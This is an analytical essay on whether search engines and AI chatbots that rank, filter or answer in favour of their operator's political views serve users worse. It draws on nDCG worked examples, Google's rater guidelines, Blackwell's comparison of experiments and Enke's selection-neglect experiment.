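# Search Results That Favour the Operator's Political Views, and Whether They Serve Users Worse

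## How search engines and chatbots select political information

A search engine finds web pages that match a user's words and puts them in order. A chatbot answers in prose, often after running a search. For almost any political question, the web holds far more pages than a person will read, so both kinds of program have to choose, and the operator (the company, government or owner that controls what they show) can influence how they choose. *Bias or Balance?* (Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski, 2026), a study of German search results before the 2024 European election, cites a survey in several European countries and the United States in which 68% of respondents called searching for political content crucial to their voting decisions. The figure was 75% for television and 47% for social media.

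Suppose the owner of a search engine thinks that rent control makes housing scarcer, and the engine therefore ranks pages that argue against rent control above pages that would otherwise have ranked higher. A supporter of rent control who searches for "effects of rent control" would have an obvious complaint. The results would look sensible to a user who shares the owner's view, and she would probably have clicked on those pages anyway. It is still not clear that the ranking serves her better, because the order of the results depends partly on the owner's beliefs, which she did not ask about.

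### The stages of selection

In its *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works*, Google divides search into crawling, indexing and serving results, and warns that not all pages make it through each stage. In crawling, software follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads what it finds. An algorithm determines which sites it visits, how often, and how many pages it takes from each. In indexing, the engine analyses the downloaded pages, groups duplicates, and stores the information in a large database called the index. Google does not promise to index any given page, and it lists low-quality content among the common reasons for leaving one out.

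An operator with a political aim could favour one side when it collects pages, without changing how it ranks them. It could crawl friendly outlets every few minutes and hostile ones once a week, so that when news breaks, the index holds mostly one side's reports. Or it could adopt a test of quality that one side's outlets tend to fail. The collection can also become unbalanced by accident, because site owners may block crawlers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with those of its AI products and found 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, CNN, the BBC and Reuters, that Google's chatbot, Gemini, never cited. All 21 had chosen a setting that bars Gemini from drawing on their pages, which leaves it with a different set of news outlets to quote.

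Slant can be present before a search engine ranks anything. *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), a study of political searches on Twitter, measured the slant of the tweets the search drew from separately from the slant that the ranking added. The tweets leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking changed that lean, in some cases reversing it.

Filtering means leaving out a result or an answer. *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), by the legal scholar Eric Goldman, collects early examples, such as Ask.com reportedly blocking results for search terms related to child sexual abuse. Few people would object to that, but the same mechanism could remove a party's website or a politically awkward topic. Even if it has no political aim, a filter against spam or hate speech will remove more of one side's pages if those pages more often resemble what the filter was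 designed to catch.

According to Google's guide, hundreds of factors determine relevance, meaning how well a page serves the purpose behind a query. People choose the factors and weights used for ranking, the order in which results appear. They can test the outcome with a score such as nDCG, which measures how close a ranking comes to the best possible order. A political preference could enter through a factor that rewards "trustworthy" outlets, if the operator mainly trusts outlets it agrees with. It could also enter through what publishers do. Schultheiß and colleagues report earlier research in which publishers with stronger commercial motives worked harder at search engine optimisation, which means making pages rank well. They suggest this partly explains why news sites crowd out the websites of parties and candidates in results before elections. Position matters because users mostly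 look at the top results and tend to follow the ranking even when those results are not the most relevant.

Search engines print a snippet under each title, usually a line or two from the page. Goldman (2011), in *"Revisiting Search Engine Bias" Article Now Online*, quotes Gord Hotchkiss, a writer on search, who said users typically take 10 to 12 seconds from first glance to first click, spread over four to seven listings. At that speed, the snippet is most of what a user learns about a page she does not open. If an article gives evidence for and against rent control, the engine can print a sentence from either side, and an operator could write a rule that prefers one. Even without political intent, software that looks for the passage closest to the user's own words will tend to return her own framing.

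Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a version of Gemini writes from pages it retrieves and links to, and Google puts them at the top by default. How often they appear depends on which queries are counted. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gave two industry estimates from July 2026, 43% and 48% of all queries. Grossman and colleagues found overviews for 51.5% of a sample of real users' queries. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found them for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, about half of which were on sport.

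Whether to answer at all can be a political choice. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of trending politics queries but on 26.6% of health queries, although health is a sensitive subject too. Google has said that it holds overviews back on sensitive topics, but it does not publish its criteria, and Xu and colleagues see signs of "undisclosed editorial discretion". Phrasing may explain some of the gap, though. In their data, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other queries. When Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress and each recent runner-up "is known for", 93.8% of the questions produced one. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether an omission is deliberate. Bickerton (2026) reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that Google blamed a "technical gap" when AI Mode, a conversational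 form of its search, named the winners of the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections but not of the 2020 one.

If the system does answer, its software also selects the sources and the wording. Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query. On debate questions, such as whether lawmakers should reform immigration law, Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of overviews opened with a yes or a no, against 5.6% of Gemini's answers. That alone is no sign of slant towards Google's views, since some of the questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, have an answer that many people on both sides would accept. But it does show how much can depend on a single sentence. An operator can shape that sentence through its instructions to the model and the examples it trains the model on,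 or unintentionally through slant already in the training text. A chatbot involves the same choices, but it offers no ordinary list of results for comparison and can answer from its training without consulting any page.

### Operator alignment and what it is not

Operator alignment is ranking, filtering or answering that favours the operator's political views, whether or not anyone intended it. The definition leaves out intent because the user gets the same page either way and outsiders can rarely establish intent. If the most useful page on rent control argues against it, an engine that ranks the page first for its usefulness is not favouring its owner's views, even if the owner agrees with the page. An unbalanced list of results therefore does not prove that the ranking algorithm is biased. As *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022) points out, the imbalance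 may come from the pages available to rank.

People easily confuse operator alignment with personalisation, which changes results according to what the operator knows about the individual user. Google already personalises by location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. An engine could also personalise by politics, showing conservative pages to conservatives and progressive pages to progressives. For a user who shares the operator's views, political personalisation and operator alignment can produce the same page, so the page alone doesn't show which one produced it. The results differ for a user with the opposite opinion, who gets pages matching her own views from a personalised engine and pages favouring the operator's views from an aligned one. The difference also affects the user who agrees with the operator,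 because if she changes her mind about rent control, a personalised engine can change her results to match and an aligned one will not.

Slant can also come from the user's wording rather than from the operator. Someone who types "death tax" will tend to find different pages from someone who types "estate tax". *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) compared what three news search engines returned for left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wordings. Schultheiß and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing of their queries may have influenced their findings. Even edits with no political content can change which sources appear. When Grossman and colleagues swapped "what is" for "what's", or added a question mark, the overlap between an overview's sources before and after averaged 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.69 for two runs of the same query.

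Commercial favouritism occurs when an operator promotes its own pages, such as shopping or video, to earn revenue. Those pages may have no political content. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite google.com and youtube.com more often than the ordinary results do, which may be a commercial problem but is not by itself a political one. Commercial and political favouritism can also mix. For example, a company might promote a government's views because it wants a contract or fears a regulator. If the company does not hold those views itself, this is not operator alignment, because the company is promoting them to please someone else.

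An operator's own choices also differ from censorship that outsiders impose on it. Goldman's essay describes how Google removed websites from its index after a copyright demand from the Church of Scientology, and put a notice about the complaint on the affected results pages. Matt Cutts, an engineer who worked against spam in Google's results, told American officials in 2011 that he knew of no reasons for changing rankings by hand except security, a court order or spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Matt Cutts Defends Google's Search Integrity* (2011). A removal under a court order reflects the court's demands and is little evidence of Google's opinions. Where a government runs the service itself, however, its restrictions are the operator's own. The White House's America.gov chatbot, for example, stopped answering some political questions on the day of its launch, as Weissert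 (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*. A change to Google Maps is harder to classify. Bickerton recounts that Google began to show users in the United States the name "Gulf of America" after President Trump ordered the change, and that Google cited a revision of the federal register of place names as its reason.

### Cutts and Goldman

In 2008, long before AI-written answers, two Google employees set out positions that later arguments still draw on. In January, at the start of an American election year, Cutts wrote *Search Quality > Politics*, a short blog post that he called his personal opinion and published only later. He argued that Google could best help its users by protecting the quality and accuracy of its results, and that skewing them towards a party would abuse users' trust. He could not remember "even the tiniest suggestion" of doing so in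 his eight years at the company. In December, another employee said he had never seen colleagues change the crawling, indexing or ranking of content they disagreed with, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Search Quality Team Says They Don't* (2008).

This is testimony about intentions from insiders with an interest in their employer's reputation. It is some evidence against a deliberate partisan scheme at Google in those years. It cannot establish that the rankings were even-handed in practice, and Cutts offered no measurements.

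Goldman argued in 2006 that automation makes search engines look objective, but that they are media companies and make editorial choices like other media companies. People decide what goes into the index. They also choose and weigh the ranking factors, which means judging what makes content valuable, and then they inspect the results and adjust the system if they dislike them. Every such choice favours some content over other content. Goldman called this search engine bias and thought it "necessary and desirable", because an engine that favoured nothing could not put useful pages first.

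Google once promised "no human involvement or manipulation of results" in its description of PageRank, the formula that scores a page by the links pointing to it. According to The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009), Google replaced that text in May 2007 with a version saying that PageRank "reflects our view of the importance of web pages". In *The role of humans in Google search*, Google engineer Matt Cutts wrote that algorithms "aren't magic" and that Google should be open to almost any signal that improves search quality.

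The two men disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. A ranking can be full of human judgement, as Goldman says, without being partisan, as Cutts says of Google's. They would disagree only over a preference that is political and also suits the audience. Cutts condemns it outright in his post. Goldman defends bias on the ground that engines shape results to satisfy their users, and the user in the rent-control case may well be satisfied. James Grimmelmann, another legal scholar, later took a position between theirs, which he summarised in The Laboratorium's *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014). He treats a search engine as an adviser to its users, so he thinks dishonesty is a ground for regulation but disagreement over the right results is not.

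Goldman also argued that competition restrains search engines. He wrote in 2011 that users who do not get relevant results lose confidence and leave, and he cited a test by Hotchkiss in which only the relevance of the top advertisement varied. Of the people who saw the relevant advertisement, 75% said they would use the engine again for a similar search, compared with 5% of those who saw the less relevant one. But he admitted that this does not fully answer the worry that people do not know which results they are not seeing. Users can see an irrelevant advertisement, but they would have to go looking for a good page on rent control that has dropped to the third page of results, and a user who agrees with everything on the first page has little reason to do so.

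## What search quality means and how a political ranking lowers it

Goldman's argument about competition depends on users noticing that their results are poor. Whether a political ranking makes results poorer is a separate question. Information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, has standard ways of scoring a list of results, so one can take a good list, reorder it to favour a political view and see how far the score falls.

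### Relevance, precision and recall

The scores begin with people who read single pages and grade their relevance. *Introduction to Information Retrieval*, a 2013 set of Stanford University lecture slides, gives the example of a search for "pool cleaner", where the judge should ask whether the page addresses the underlying need, not just whether it contains those words. Some research, such as *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, uses "relevance" to mean what the engine's own software predicts. That definition is unsuitable here because software with a political tilt would score well by its own predictions.

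Precision is the share of returned pages that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant pages that the engine returns. Suppose an engine knows of five pages for the query "effects of rent control", four of them relevant to some degree, and returns all five. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1. If the operator pushes one of the best pages to the bottom, neither number changes, because the engine still returns the same five pages. If the operator removes that page, three of the four remaining pages are relevant and one of the four relevant pages is missing, so precision and recall both fall to 0.75.

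Precision and recall can change when a search engine removes pages from its results, but not when it reorders them. They also count a page that barely helps the same as one that fully answers the question. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) argued in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* that highly relevant documents should come first because large systems overwhelm people with output. Their scores add up the relevance of the listed pages, giving more credit for better pages and for higher positions.

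### A worked example

The version in common use today is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain:

DCG = the sum, over positions *i*, of (2^relevance − 1) / log₂(*i* + 1)

nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the best attainable order)

With grades from 0 to 3, the numerator is 0, 1, 3 or 7. The denominator is 1 in first place, 1.58 in second, 2 in third, 2.32 in fourth and 2.58 in fifth, so a page in fifth place scores about 39% of what it would score in first.

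Suppose the judges give a 3 to a survey of the economic research on rent control and another 3 to a study of tenants who kept their homes because of it. A news explainer gets 2, an opinion column gets 1, and a page about car hire gets 0. The engine's owner opposes rent control and dislikes the tenant study. In the ideal order, the total is 7 + 4.42 + 1.5 + 0.43 + 0 = 13.35, and the score is 1. If the engine moves the tenant study to fifth place, the pages below it move up, the total is 7 + 1.89 + 0.5 + 0 + 2.71 = 12.10, and the score is 0.91. If the engine drops the study altogether, the total also loses the study's 2.71 points, and the score is 0.70.

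A landlord who agrees with the owner about rent control may need to know which buildings a new rent cap covers. If only a tenants' union has published the list, its page gets a 3 and every other page gets a 0.

| What the engine does with the disfavoured page | "Effects of rent control" | Only one page answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in its ideal place | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moves it to third place | 0.96 | 0.50 |
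| Moves it to fifth place | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Removes it | 0.70 | 0.00 |

How much a user loses depends on the query, and mainly on what else the user could read. For the general question, the survey is still at the top, so the user has lost one of two good pages. The landlord has lost the answer to his question, and agreeing with the owner doesn't help him. A search for a party's own website is similar. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the people who rate its search results, gives the top rating to the site a user is clearly looking for, even if its quality is very low, because people "are allowed to search for any website".

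Filtering lowers the scores in both columns more than demotion does. This is true in general, because both leave the other pages in the same order, but a relevant page moved to the bottom still earns some credit, which removal takes away. The two have the same effect only if the bottom is so far down that nobody looks there. Researchers often count just the first ten results, which treats a page in eleventh place as if it had been removed. This is somewhat reasonable, since *Evaluation Metrics* cites studies in which more than 70% of clicks fell on the first page.

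The exact figures depend on how grades are converted to points. If a page earns its plain grade, so that a 3 is worth three points instead of seven, demotion to fifth place gives 0.94 and removal gives 0.75, but the order of the outcomes stays the same. The choice of which pages count towards the "best attainable" order can mislead more seriously. The 0.70 comes from comparing the filtered list with the best order of all five pages. If the operator compared it with the best order of the four remaining pages, the list would score a perfect 1, because those four are in the right order. A company that tests its ranking only on pages in its own index therefore cannot measure what it lost by keeping a page out.

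An AI-written answer has no list of positions, so the formula does not apply to it directly. Google tells its raters to judge result blocks that show content on the results page based on the block alone if most users would not click further. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reported that the latest revision of the manual added examples for rating AI Overviews. If a user reads only the answer, leaving the tenant study out of it is closer to filtering than to demotion.

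### When a political criterion costs nothing

A political criterion lowers an ideal ranking's score only when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one, or removes a relevant page. A rule that applies only to individual political pages doesn't affect a search for bicycle repair shops. But an operator who demotes a whole newspaper for its politics also demotes its recipes and match reports, which makes non-political searches worse too.

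The engine can also put tied pages in any order without lowering its score. The research survey and the tenant study both have a 3, so either one can come first and the score is still 1. An operator could therefore settle every such tie in favour of its own side. How often it could do so depends partly on the number of grades. With only four, many pages will tie. On a finer scale, some of those pages would get different grades, and putting the lower-graded one first would slightly reduce the score.

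I would be too quick, though, to treat a tie in nDCG as a tie for the reader.

The formula grades each page on its own, so a page that repeats the one above it gets full credit. If ten pages tie and the engine always puts the five that agree with the operator first, the score stays at 1, but a user who reads only those five sees one side. Google's own standards go further than the formula. Its manual calls for results that reflect the "natural diversity of meanings and points of view" when a search involves many perspectives. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 advice to site owners describes originality as offering information or perspectives that other websites do not already have.

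A political rule can raise the score by luck if the engine had been ranking the disfavoured pages too high. But a correction aimed at relevance would have raised it at least as much. No order can score higher than the best order by relevance, so adding a political aim to that order cannot raise the score.

### Whether relevance is politically neutral

The discussion so far takes the grades as given, but people assign them. If those people lean one way politically, a ranking can score 1 and still be slanted.

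*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google uses about 16,000 raters, employed by outside companies, who score results on two scales. "Needs Met", a form of graded relevance, measures how well a result serves the person who typed the query, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. "Page Quality" runs from Lowest to Highest and ignores the query. Raters consider how well the page achieves its purpose, the reputation of the site and its authors, and their experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. The scales overlap because an untrustworthy page cannot get the second-highest Needs Met rating, however well it matches the query.

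Google uses ratings to test proposed changes, often by showing raters the old and new results side by side. It also trains parts of its ranking on the ratings. Trial slides published by the US Department of Justice (2023) from its antitrust case against Google list a component trained on documents, queries, click logs and rating data. Search Engine Roundtable, covering the court's ruling of September 2025, describes the same component as using 70 days of search logs plus raters' scores. No single rating changes a page's position, but a political lean in the ratings could therefore affect the rankings.

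Several of the manual's rules work against such a lean. Raters must not base ratings on their political views and should remember that users have all kinds of political affiliations. The manual does not treat queries on controversial topics as having one simple answer. A page is not misleading merely because it is one-sided or polarising. To count as harmfully misleading, it must be capable of causing harm and must also either be clearly inaccurate, contradict well-established expert consensus or lack any reasonable basis. The manual gives the relative effectiveness of different healthcare systems as an example of a reasonably debatable subject. A rater who followed these rules could give high marks to both the survey and the tenant study.

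Other rules can let politics affect the ratings. Pages about elections, public institutions and issues of public interest can fall under "Your Money or Your Life", which has the strictest standards for accuracy and trust. On those topics raters judge a site's reputation by what experts in the field think of it, and for news sites they treat prestigious awards as strong evidence. The lowest rating goes to harmful unsubstantiated theories, "especially those that could erode confidence in public institutions". Raters must also represent the "cultural standards" of their locale. If one political camp trusts professional bodies and award juries less, and its outlets win fewer awards, its pages will tend to get lower grades even from raters with no political motive. The manual also suggests using Google searches to research a site's reputation, which makes the process somewhat circular.

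So the objection is right that relevance, as engines measure it, may not be politically neutral in its effects. But a political ranking can still do harm, and biased grades, if anything, hide part of it. Suppose the raters gave the tenant study a 2 because its publisher was little known, when it deserved a 3. Moving the study to fifth place would then appear to lower the quality score by about 0.02 instead of 0.09.

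An average score can also hide damage to a small share of queries. Google combines ratings into a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. Pandu Nayak, then its vice president of search, told the court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by roughly half a point, according to Rijo. A transcript from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2023) mentions a gap of 3.9 points between Google and Bing in March 2022, though one witness thought that figure overstated. If losing Wikipedia would lower the score by half a point, demoting one side's pages on a few hundred political queries would hardly change it, even if some of those queries were left without a good answer.

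### Telling a quality signal from a political criterion

A quality signal, such as accurate sourcing, helps predict how useful a page is, whichever side the page supports. It may still correlate with politics if one side's outlets source their claims better on some topic. A political criterion depends on which side a page supports, whatever the operator calls it. For example, a list of "trusted outlets" is a political criterion if the operator made it by removing outlets that support rent control.

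When President Trump complained in 2018 that Google showed only negative news about him, the company replied, in a statement quoted in *Evaluation Metrics*, that "we don't bias our results toward any political ideology". Google was denying that it uses political views as a ranking criterion. That could be true even if its quality signals favour one side on average, so counting left-wing and right-wing results can neither confirm nor refute it.

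Better evidence would come from changing a page's politics while holding its quality fixed. A researcher could write two versions of an article on rent control, with the same author and equally good sources, that reach opposite conclusions. A quality signal should score them about the same. This test works best where the evidence is mixed or the dispute is about values, because on a settled factual question one conclusion is wrong and should score lower. With real pages, researchers can have judges rate quality without knowing the publisher, then check whether political side still predicts rank among pages of equal quality. The Economist built a statistical model on a similar principle.

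It also helps to look at topics on which the owner disagrees with the experts, because a rule that favours expert consensus should sometimes hurt the owner's side. If the engine enforces the rule on rent control, where the owner likes the result, but relaxes it on a subject where the owner dislikes the result, the owner is applying the rule as a political criterion. Separate panels of left-wing and right-wing raters would help too. If a new signal improves Needs Met ratings in both panels, it is probably measuring quality. If it improves them in one panel and lowers them in the other, politics is the more likely explanation, although one panel may also be better informed.

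The most direct evidence is in the company's internal test records. Google says it ran 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023 and launched 4,781 changes to search after these and other tests. If a company launched a change that pushed one political side's pages down even though raters preferred the old results, the change would be hard to explain as an improvement in quality. Outsiders seldom see such records unless a court orders their release.

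None of these tests works well when an operator has several defensible measures of quality and picks the one that suits its politics, because each measure might pass on its own. The evidence would have to be about the choice of measure, for instance that the company rejected one that predicted usefulness better.

### When users do the grading

A user who agrees with the search engine's owner may rate the tenant study as less relevant than an impartial judge would, simply because she dislikes its conclusion. If quality is defined by users' own judgments, it could rise as the results become more slanted.

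Search engines learn from users. According to a trial exhibit from the US Department of Justice, a Google engineer said the company fits most of its ranking signals to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels. One basic signal has historically been how long a user stays on a page before returning to the results. In that data, a user who leaves after ten seconds because the page annoys her looks much the same as one who leaves because it is useless.

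The five-page example shows how the scores could reverse. Suppose she gives the tenant study a 1 and agrees with the judges about everything else. The unslanted list, with the survey first and the tenant study second, then scores 0.97 by her grades and 1 by the judges'. Moving the study to fifth place raises the score to almost 1 by her grades but lowers it to 0.91 by the judges'. Removing the study altogether gives 0.96 by her grades, slightly less than the unslanted list, because she still finds the study a little useful.

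However, the owner's ranking goes to everyone. A user with opposite views might give the tenant study a 3 and the survey a 1. Her score falls from 0.75 to 0.62 when the study moves to fifth place, far more than the first user gains. With equal numbers of each, the average falls from 0.86 to 0.81, and in this example about 85% of users would have to share the owner's view before the slanted order had the higher average. The slant would therefore lower the average score of an engine with a politically mixed public, even if users did all the grading. It might not do so for an engine whose users mostly agree with its owner, and the owner could conclude from the engine's own data that the slant was an improvement.

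Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of the search. If she types "arguments against rent control" because she is preparing a speech, pages on her side are more relevant, and the engine should put them first. The same is true if she wants to read something she will enjoy. But if she wants to know what rent control does, her dislike of a finding is no reason to grade the page lower, and the judges' 3 is the better measure of how well it serves her. If she has good reason to distrust the people who wrote the page, though, her lower grade is some evidence about its reliability. Neither set of grades directly measures how much the page would help her make a decision, such as how to vote on a rent cap.

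## The argument that users who share the operator's views are harmed

The argument that a political ranking harms even users who share the operator's views has four premises:

1. Users search for purposes that a page can serve whatever its politics.
2. A political criterion sometimes puts a less useful page above a more useful one.
3. Users cannot see or undo the change.
4. Nothing they would choose makes up for it.

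A landlord who opposes rent control might use a search engine whose owner opposes it too. If all four premises are true, he sometimes gets a worse page of results, cannot repair the loss himself, and gets nothing in return that he would have wanted. None of the premises mentions his opinions, so the argument applies to him even though he agrees with the owner.

The fall in nDCG when the engine demoted or removed the tenant study already supports the second premise. The fourth needs separate treatment because it conflicts with models by the political scientist Randall Calvert and the economist Wing Suen, in which a reader can do best with a source that shares his leanings. The remaining premises concern what users search for and whether they can see or undo what the operator did.

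### What users want from a political search

People sometimes want political search results to reflect their own opinions, but less often than one might think.

Suppose a campaigner is preparing her candidate for a debate and needs the speech in which the opponent set out his housing plan. The transcript is the most useful page for her, even though she dislikes everything in the speech. An article from her own side mocking it is a poor substitute, because it may quote only two sentences of a forty-minute speech, and quote them unfairly. If her candidate repeats a misquotation on stage, the opponent will correct him. An engine that ranks the opponent's website lower therefore hinders the operator's own side.

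A voter has heard that the candidate he supports took money from a property developer. He hopes the rumour is false, but that doesn't affect which page would settle the question. He may need to know the answer before he donates, or before he tells a neighbour that the rumour is false. If it is false, an operator who supports the candidate wants the same page at the top as he does, but if it is true, the best pages are the ones this operator would most like to hide. The voter could see much the same reassuring results either way, so he can't use them to find out whether the rumour is true.

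A user who agrees with the operator about taxes but not about immigration is like-minded for some of her searches and an opponent for the rest. Full agreement is probably uncommon. If someone had an 80% chance of agreeing with the operator on each of five independent issues, she would agree on all five only about a third of the time. Real opinions cluster, so the true share would be higher. If the operator demotes a whole newspaper for its line on immigration, a user who shares the operator's views on taxes can lose useful pages about taxes too.

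The hardest case for the first premise is a user who only wants reassurance. His party has had a bad week and he searches for news about it to cheer himself up, so a page's politics is part of what makes it useful to him. He could often put that wish into his query, and an engine that ranks by relevance would then find him cheerful pages without favouring its owner's politics. Some reassurance also works only if it is sincere. A patient relieved by a clear scan would feel differently on learning that the clinic never reports any other result. Still, the argument fails when a user types a neutral query, wants comfort and does not care whether it is justified, because he may well get a better page from an operator who shares his views.

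It is hard to say how many searches are like his. The survey in which most respondents called political searches crucial to their votes suggests that many people search to decide something, but some may have given that answer because it sounded more respectable. The first premise is safest if it covers only people who want to find something out or get something done.

### Blackwell's result

Statistics has a general result about when one source of information is worse than another. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if a person who has the first can do at least as well as a person who has the second, whatever the decision. An experiment here can be anything whose outcome depends on the truth, such as a laboratory test, a newspaper report or a page of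 search results.

Blackwell linked this definition to whether one signal could have been made from the other. A signal that is a degraded copy of another is never worth more than the original to any decision-maker, whatever their views.

Garbling is the technical name for making a degraded copy of a signal. The copy is made by a rule, which may involve chance, that depends only on the original signal and not on any further knowledge of the truth. A friend who passes on the weather forecast but mishears it one day in five is garbling it. An assistant who collects reviews of a restaurant and replaces each bad one with a copy of a good one is also garbling. The assistant has not eaten there, so his changes cannot add information about the food.

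The proof of this half of the result is short. Anyone who has the original can make the degraded copy herself by applying the same rule, and then act on the copy. She can therefore always do at least as well as someone who has only the copy, and she may do better by using what the copy leaves out. This is true whatever her opinions or aims, and whether or not she agrees with the operator. The other half, which is harder to prove, is that if one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the second must be equivalent to a degraded copy of the first.

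The result applies neatly to an engine that removes pages or replaces them with copies of pages it already shows. It applies less neatly to one that fills the space with pages the user would not otherwise have seen, because those may contain facts of their own. Neither list is then a degraded copy of the other, and which is better depends on the decision the user is making. The result also does not cover an operator who knows which contrary reports are wrong and removes only those. That operator adds knowledge, which could benefit users, but is selecting reports by accuracy rather than by political side.

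Blackwell's comparison also assumes a reader who can take in the whole signal without spending time or effort, draws the right conclusions from it, and cares more about the outcome of her decision than about having pleasant beliefs. Real users have limited time, and a user who can read only two pages faces a different problem from one who reads everything.

### A worked example

A voter has to decide whether to support a rent cap. Before searching, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the cap would do more harm than good. She consults a source that is right 80% of the time, whether her view is true or false.

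If she makes 100 such decisions and her prior is accurate, her view is right in 60 of them. The source supports her view in 48 of those 60 and contradicts it in 12. In the other 40, where her view is wrong, the source contradicts it in 32 and supports it in 8.

When the source agrees with her, she is right in 48 cases out of 56, or 86%, so she should keep her view. When the source disagrees, she is right in only 12 cases out of 44, or 27%, so she should change her mind. If she follows the source every time, she is right in 48 + 32 = 80 cases, compared with 60 if she had kept her view without searching.

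Now suppose that the operator shares her view and replaces every contrary report with an agreeable page that looks like a genuine report. She sees support in all 100 cases, keeps her view in all of them, and is right in 60. The search has become worthless to her. She also thinks she is 86% likely to be right, when the real figure is 60%. If the operator replaces only half of the contrary reports, she is right in 70 cases.

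How much she loses depends on how firmly she holds her view. With a prior of 0.9, one contrary report would lower her confidence only to 69% and leave her choice unchanged, so hiding it would not harm her in this decision. This is why Blackwell's result is that filtered results are never worth more, not that they are always worth less. A second, independent contrary report would lower her confidence to 36% and change her mind. A committed supporter is therefore less likely to be harmed by missing one opposing page than by missing all of them.

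### When the user can see the gap

Suppose the operator removes the contrary reports but leaves a blank space in place of each one. If the voter knows the operator's rule, a blank gives her the same information as a contrary report. She changes her mind whenever she sees one, and she is again right in 80 cases. Google's notice about the Church of Scientology's complaint was a real example of a gap that users could see.

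The harm therefore depends on the third premise. If users could see every omission and interpret it correctly, an operator would achieve nothing by hiding contrary reports.

However, when agreeable pages replace contrary reports and look just like real ones, a voter who knows that the operator follows this rule becomes less confident but chooses no better. She is no longer impressed by agreeable pages, so her confidence falls from 86% to the correct 60%. But she still cannot tell the 56 cases in which the source really agreed with her from the 44 in which it did not, so she chooses correctly in only 60 of the 100.

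A missing report also loses its value to the user if the source may simply have had nothing to report. Suppose the source has something to report in only half of 100 cases. With an honest engine, she would choose correctly in 70 cases: 40 of the 50 with a report, and 30 of the 50 where she has to rely on her prior. If the operator removes reports that contradict her view, she sees no report in 72 cases, 50 because the source had none and 22 because the operator hid it. Her view is right in exactly half of those 72, so whether she keeps or abandons it when she sees no report, she is right in 60 cases overall, even though she understands the operator's rule and reasons perfectly.

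| What the voter sees | Right choices out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Every report | 80 |
| Agreeable pages in place of half the contrary reports | 70 |
| Agreeable pages in place of all the contrary reports | 60 |
| A blank in place of each contrary report, correctly understood | 80 |
| Every report, from a source with something to report half the time | 70 |
| The same source, with blanks in place of contrary reports | 60 |

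Search is closer to the unfavourable rows. A user seldom knows how many good pages oppose her view, and when the engine removes one, it moves another page up to fill the gap. If she sees ten results that agree with her, she can't tell from them whether the engine removed ten opposing pages or found none.

Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2021), in *Learning from Shared News*, reached a similar conclusion about news that people get from friends. In their model, some friends pass on only the reports that favour one side. A person who fully understands how her friends select reports will adjust for it, and her beliefs will not be systematically distorted. But if she underestimates how often her friends come across news, she will take their silence to mean that there was nothing to tell. When each report is weak enough evidence, even a small mistake of this kind can eventually make her certain of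 whatever most of her one-sided friends favour, whether or not it is true. If the reports are more reliable, she learns the truth despite the selection. If the same holds for search, hiding pages would be most dangerous on questions where any single page proves little, probably including the effects of a rent cap.

### How people treat evidence they do not see

Researchers use the term "selection neglect" for the failure to correct for missing evidence. People who show it form their beliefs as if the evidence they see were representative of all the evidence.

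Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied how people handle information selected to match their views, using numbers in place of politics. In each task at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more money the better they estimated the average of the six. Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side she had guessed and held back those on the other side, except any it needed to reach a minimum of three.

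Participants had enough information to correct for this. Someone who had guessed "above" could work out that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. Enke compared 74 people in this position with a control group of 38, who saw the same numbers plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one. The two groups had the same information, so they should have given the same answers.

In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while two low numbers stayed hidden. The best estimate was 110, but the average of the visible numbers was 130. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the group with hidden numbers. Over all eight tasks, expected earnings from the estimates were €6.33 for participants with hidden numbers and €10.32 for the control group.

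When Enke added an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers that participants could not see, neglect fell by about half. This suggests that many people had not thought about those numbers, and that conceptual difficulty was not the main cause of the gap. Neglect rose when the visible numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were no harder to work out. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference. Ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation, because participants had to correctly answer questions about how the source worked before they could start.

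The averages don't show how sharply participants differed. In the main experiment and two variants, about half of the participants answered consistently enough for Enke to classify them, and 87% of these either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. If search users are similar, the same slanted results page might barely affect one like-minded user and completely mislead another.

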